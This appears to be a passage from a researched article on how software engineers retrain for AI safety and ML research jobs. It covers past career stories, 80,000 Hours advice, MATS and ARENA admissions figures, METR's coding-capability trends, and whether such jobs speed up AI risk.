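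80,000 Hours gives two tests for contributors, Jones's and one from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. At 40 hours a week, 300 hours is seven and a half weeks, slightly more than Ziegler spent on all his algorithms. DeepMind's test is for engineers who have already learned the basics, so it does not mean that a beginner could prepare in that time.

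Some of the study advice would have been familiar to Brown. The recommended reading includes *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the textbook he used, and a suggested first project is a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten characters. 80,000 Hours considers mathematics much less important than programming and practical ML. In its advice on theoretical research, it also warns that learning independently is "fairly tough for many" because they have less structure and mentoring. Brown had fellow students at South Park Commons and Ziegler had his housemate, so neither is a good example of succeeding alone.

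The review says that the jobs can be very hard to get, partly because the field has too few managers, and that preparing for them may take several years, though exceptionally talented people have moved from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

80,000 Hours has changed little of this advice since. In October 2025, its software engineering review still had almost the same wording as in February 2022, including the pay figures. As of August 2026, its archive listed no update to the research review after August 2024. In a separate introduction, *Software and tech skills*, the organisation recommends trying AI coding assistants and expects many software jobs to depend heavily on them, but that page's last listed update was in December 2023. The organisation did revise a list of study resources in September 2025, when it still featured Olsson's guide and the podcast among its highlights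 on safety research. An engineer who follows this advice in 2026 is therefore relying largely on what employers wanted between 2018 and 2024.

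## Does the route work for other engineers?

Brown doubts that his 2015 plan would suit people now, but he did not suggest a replacement. At the end of the Lightcone interview, a host asked what he would tell his younger self. According to InfoCaptor's transcript, he recommended taking more risks and choosing work that would impress his friends or make "a more idealized version of yourself" proud. The host took this to mean that degrees and jobs at famous technology companies no longer mattered, and Brown agreed. In 2014, however, his friends thought his own plan was weird, so they would have been poor guides.

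The syllabus is the easiest part of Brown's route to update. He learned to classify images because courses taught that in 2015. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches ML skills for AI safety work, now spends a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, and designing tests for language models.

### What an engineer can copy, and what it costs

Anyone who can program can follow much of Brown's method by taking courses, reading papers with a group, practising on working code and continuing to write to people at a laboratory. But they can't copy his friendship with a co-founder of OpenAI, or his chance to join when it had about 20 employees. Anthropic's *Research Engineer Scientist*, an advert on the job site Simplify, lists the company's size as 5,001 to 10,000 employees. A company that large has far more jobs to fill, but a message to one of its founders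 is much less likely to lead to a job.

Brown's other advantages are common among engineers but not universal. He had a master's degree from MIT and several years of startup experience, and he could save enough in three months to live on for six.

A careful email can partly make up for not having a friend at a laboratory. Chris Olah, the researcher without a degree, told Wiblin that 99% of the unsolicited emails he received were terrible, so a good one could easily be the best of his week. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he advised people to choose a less famous researcher, read that person's papers closely and ask thoughtful questions about them. He had spent a week on some of his own emails.

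Time off is expensive for a well-paid engineer. Someone who earns $200,000 a year and spends $5,000 a month would lose $100,000 in pre-tax pay over six months without work, and would need $30,000 in savings to live on. If the job search takes another three months, those figures rise to $150,000 and $45,000. The advertised Anthropic job pays at least $350,000 a year, $150,000 more than the old one, so a successful applicant would recover the lost pay in about a year. Someone who fails and returns to the old salary would not recover it. Ignoring tax and company shares, an engineer who would keep the new job for three years needs a one-in-three chance of success to break even on average.

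Funded programmes reduce the loss of income. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, paid its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks and covered housing and meals. The same engineer would have earned about $46,000 in that time. Anthropic also offers funded fellowships with mentorship, and describes them as open to technical people regardless of previous experience.

### Why success stories mislead

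The chance of success is the hardest number to find, because most published accounts come from people who succeeded. Suppose 1,000 engineers study full time for six months and 10 of them get research jobs. A journalist who interviews only those 10 learns that they all took courses, rebuilt algorithms and kept going when it was hard. This makes the method look reliable, even though it worked for only 1% of the people who tried it and the other 990 may have done the same things.

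This selection effect can also hide the reasons for success. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 had a friend at a laboratory, and six of the 10 jobs went to people in this group. Their success rate was 12%, compared with 0.4% for everyone else, so they were nearly 30 times as likely to succeed. The advantage would look modest to the journalist, who would interview six people with a friend and four without, unless he or she also counted the people who failed. None of the accounts of Brown's career include such a count.

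Brockman's story is unusual because it includes a failure. In July 2017 he tried to train a network to play Dota by imitating recorded human games. He says he sometimes couldn't tell which version of his code had produced a result. A colleague used his work as a starting point, then found a way to do better without it. Brockman gave up on machine learning for that project.

He tried again in November 2018, giving himself three months. He studied the language modules of a curriculum that OpenAI had written for its own trainees and built a chatbot based on GPT-1. The chatbot became so slow that he had to change code throughout GPT-1. He threw away several attempts, but by the time it worked he understood how the whole model fitted together. He felt ready to benefit from OpenAI's experts only after the three months, and two of its leading researchers agreed to advise him.

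Brockman concluded that most good programmers could do the same if they knew the mathematics or were willing to learn it. He had seen engineers retrain in a few months on OpenAI's programmes. This is decent evidence that engineers can learn the work, although OpenAI had selected those trainees. His account doesn't show whether they could get hired elsewhere, because he already worked at the laboratory he had co-founded. It does show that having experts nearby is not enough, since he still started slowly, which he blamed mainly on his reluctance to be a beginner again.

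Olah had no degree or laboratory of his own, but in 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He thought the fellowship's endorsement mattered more than the money, because the adults around him stopped objecting. Despite his own success, he tells almost everyone who asks that they should go to university. He makes an exception for people who have already finished a large project of their own without anyone pushing them, and who can spare the time.

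Olah attributed his early success to a rare combination of skills. For a while he may have been the best in the world at doing both art and machine learning, though he was not exceptional at either. Brown combined machine learning with distributed systems. Engineers who copy either combination years later overlook that it was valuable because few people had it.

The route had not worked for some of the people who replied to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. The self-taught programmer who had been trying for four years thought the field called its work an emergency but hired only the top 1% of programmers, and only those who could live in the San Francisco Bay Area. About 500 people had just applied for a single training camp run by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Anthropic had rejected another reader five minutes before they commented. Comment threads attract frustrated people,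 so we can't estimate a failure rate from these replies either.

### What laboratories ask for

The most encouraging published figures are on Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. In November 2026 the company said about half its technical staff had no prior ML experience and about half had PhDs. It told engineers to apply as engineers, because they would do better in the interviews and have as much influence as anyone else.

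The published figures don't show how much these two halves overlap. An engineer like Brown in 2014, with no doctorate and no ML experience, would want to know what share of the staff came in with neither. It could be anywhere from zero, if everyone without ML experience had a PhD in another subject such as physics, to 50%, if none of them had a PhD. The figures also cover only people Anthropic hired, including some from its early years, and not those it turned down.

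Job adverts vary just as widely. One Anthropic post in model development lists a master's degree or PhD among its qualifications. The research job on Simplify lists a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. A third advert, on the job board of the investor Index Ventures, requires no formal education or ML research experience, but the work is building software for business customers. The adverts show that some research jobs at Anthropic are open to people without a doctorate, but three adverts are too few to show what is typical of a company with thousands of employees.

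Smaller safety organisations have little room for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight of them on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, suited people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. A research team may see even an engineer with ten years' experience as a beginner.

Applicants describe much the same market. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, wrote that each new job seemed to attract hundreds of people with excellent credentials. Another career changer began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and prioritized applications for about seven months. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, they called entry-level positions "practically impossible" for entry-level people to get and advised those with enough savings to start doing the work instead.

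Personal contacts may matter even more now than they did for Brown. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quoted managers who had stopped relying on open applications because so many were poor or written with AI. One had spent months trying to fill two senior posts, and every good interview had come through the company's network. These managers were hiring software engineers in general, but AI laboratories recruit from the same pool.

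### How people fare in training programmes

Training programmes count the people they reject, so their figures are the best available check on the success stories. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied to the fellowship's summer 2026 round. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 189 of the finalists as people they would take, and 126 applicants (5.7%) received offers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose 70% from the previous round.

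Applicants could tick several research areas. Computing infrastructure, the area closest to Brown's speciality, had the lowest success rate, with six offers among the 277 people who ticked it. The number is small, and these applicants may have been weaker in other ways, but the result doesn't suggest that infrastructure skills are an easy way in.

MATS also tested which skills separated the finalists whom mentors ranked from those they passed over. For its largest area, experimental research, it had scored each applicant on five qualities and combined the scores using weights chosen by judgment. Afterwards, analysts used the outcomes for 480 finalists to calculate which weights would have predicted the mentors' choices best. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the results:

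| Quality | Weight MATS used | Weight that fitted the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| ML engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The zero for ML engineering may understate the skill's value. All 480 had already passed a filter that rewarded it, so the remaining differences may have been small, and the score may overlap with those for programming and mathematics. Still, an engineer who spends six months taking courses and reimplementing algorithms is mostly improving the skill that helped least at the final stage. According to MATS (2026), teams working on the control and oversight of AI systems valued software engineering more, while those studying the inside of neural networks put more weight on mathematics and research.

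A rejection is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. In three rounds, a standard programming test predicted whom MATS admitted, but its scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. People who apply again also do better. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of newcomers. Persistence may explain part of this difference, but so may selection, since people who came close the first time have more reason to reapply.

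Outcomes look good for people who get into MATS, which says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. But they had passed a demanding selection, and some would have found such jobs anyway. MATS's 2025 alumni survey is less reliable, because the programme has trained about 450 people but received 123 replies, and it warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

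ARENA is closer to Brown's period of study because it teaches skills rather than placing people in research teams. It accepted about 5 to 6% of 571 applicants for its summer 2026 course, and 26 people finished. Earlier groups had leaned towards mid-career software engineers. This time only one participant came straight from a software engineering job, and twelve had a doctorate or were working towards one.

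The teaching seems to work. Participants' average confidence that they could build a DQN program, one of the algorithms Ziegler practised, rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of ten. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks instead of five. One said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Brown got that structure and motivation from his study group.

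There is less evidence on jobs. Six of the 26 had full-time positions in the field by the last day, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because of people they had met or opportunities they had found on the course. The survey was taken on the last day, so it leaves out any later offers the course may have led to.

### What AI coding does to the value of engineering

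AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a plan built on programming skill may be out of date before anyone finishes it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

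Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, had found the same rate but projected that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. If this rate continues, by the time an engineer who starts today has studied for six months and applied for jobs for three, models will be able to handle tasks nearly six times as long as they can now. Those tasks would take about 150 hours, or almost four working weeks, which is similar to Jones's 2021 test for engineers of a few weeks' work on a major ML library.

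One view is that the route is much less valuable now that AI models can write code. Laboratories hired engineers like Brown because research needed a lot of difficult code and few people could write it. If models write the code, a laboratory needs fewer people to do so. A portfolio of reimplemented algorithms also proves less to an employer, because a model could have produced it.

The other view is that good engineers become more valuable, because each of them can run many more experiments. Someone still has to choose the experiments, notice when a result is too good to be true and decide how to use scarce computing power. Brown made a similar distinction in 2025, when he compared Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a junior engineer that could do some things a very senior one would struggle with, but was less good at knowing what work to do. The research job on Simplify, which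 pays up to $500,000 a year, is a sign that there is still demand for people.

For a newcomer, the pessimistic view seems closer to the truth about coding skill alone. The optimistic view depends on judgment, which people mostly develop by doing research, and the MATS results suggest that mentors already select for it. Judgment may not stay scarce either, since METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A newcomer would therefore probably gain more now from six months on a small research project with a clear question than from six months of courses and reimplementation. Some hand-coding practice is still necessary, because Anthropic uses live programming exercises in its technical interviews and expects candidates to know basic syntax.

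### The risk of speeding up AI

An engineer who succeeds on this route may still make AI more dangerous. In a 2023 review of jobs at leading AI companies, 80,000 Hours argued that faster progress probably leaves society less time to prepare for the risks. It advised people not to take certain jobs, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt very confident that the company was a force for good. Brown did similar work for the scaling laws research and GPT-3, so the objection applies to the most distinctive part of his career.

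One reply is that some safety experiments need the most advanced models, which people outside the companies may not be able to use. Another is that employees can push for caution, refuse harmful work or report it. A careful company at the front of the field might also set standards for others and use its own systems to reduce risks. And it is often hard to tell safety research from other research in advance. Brown's 2017 paper on learning from human preferences was about safety, but companies later used its method to help turn language models into popular products.

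Those replies are stronger for some jobs than for others. An engineer on a safety team can point to the research that needs a frontier model. An engineer who makes training cheaper has to trust the company to use its lead well, and employees are badly placed to judge whether it will. 80,000 Hours warned that people absorb their colleagues' views without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them before they took the job. It suggested keeping enough savings to be able to leave. It also asked 22 well-informed people whether those worried about AI should take jobs that advance it, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another.

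Competition for jobs weakens the arguments both for and against joining an AI company. If a company has hundreds of good applicants, refusing its offer hardly slows it down, because someone similar will accept. For the same reason, a person who joins its safety team adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best candidate would have done. That difference could still be large for someone with a rare skill, or for someone willing to object when others would not.
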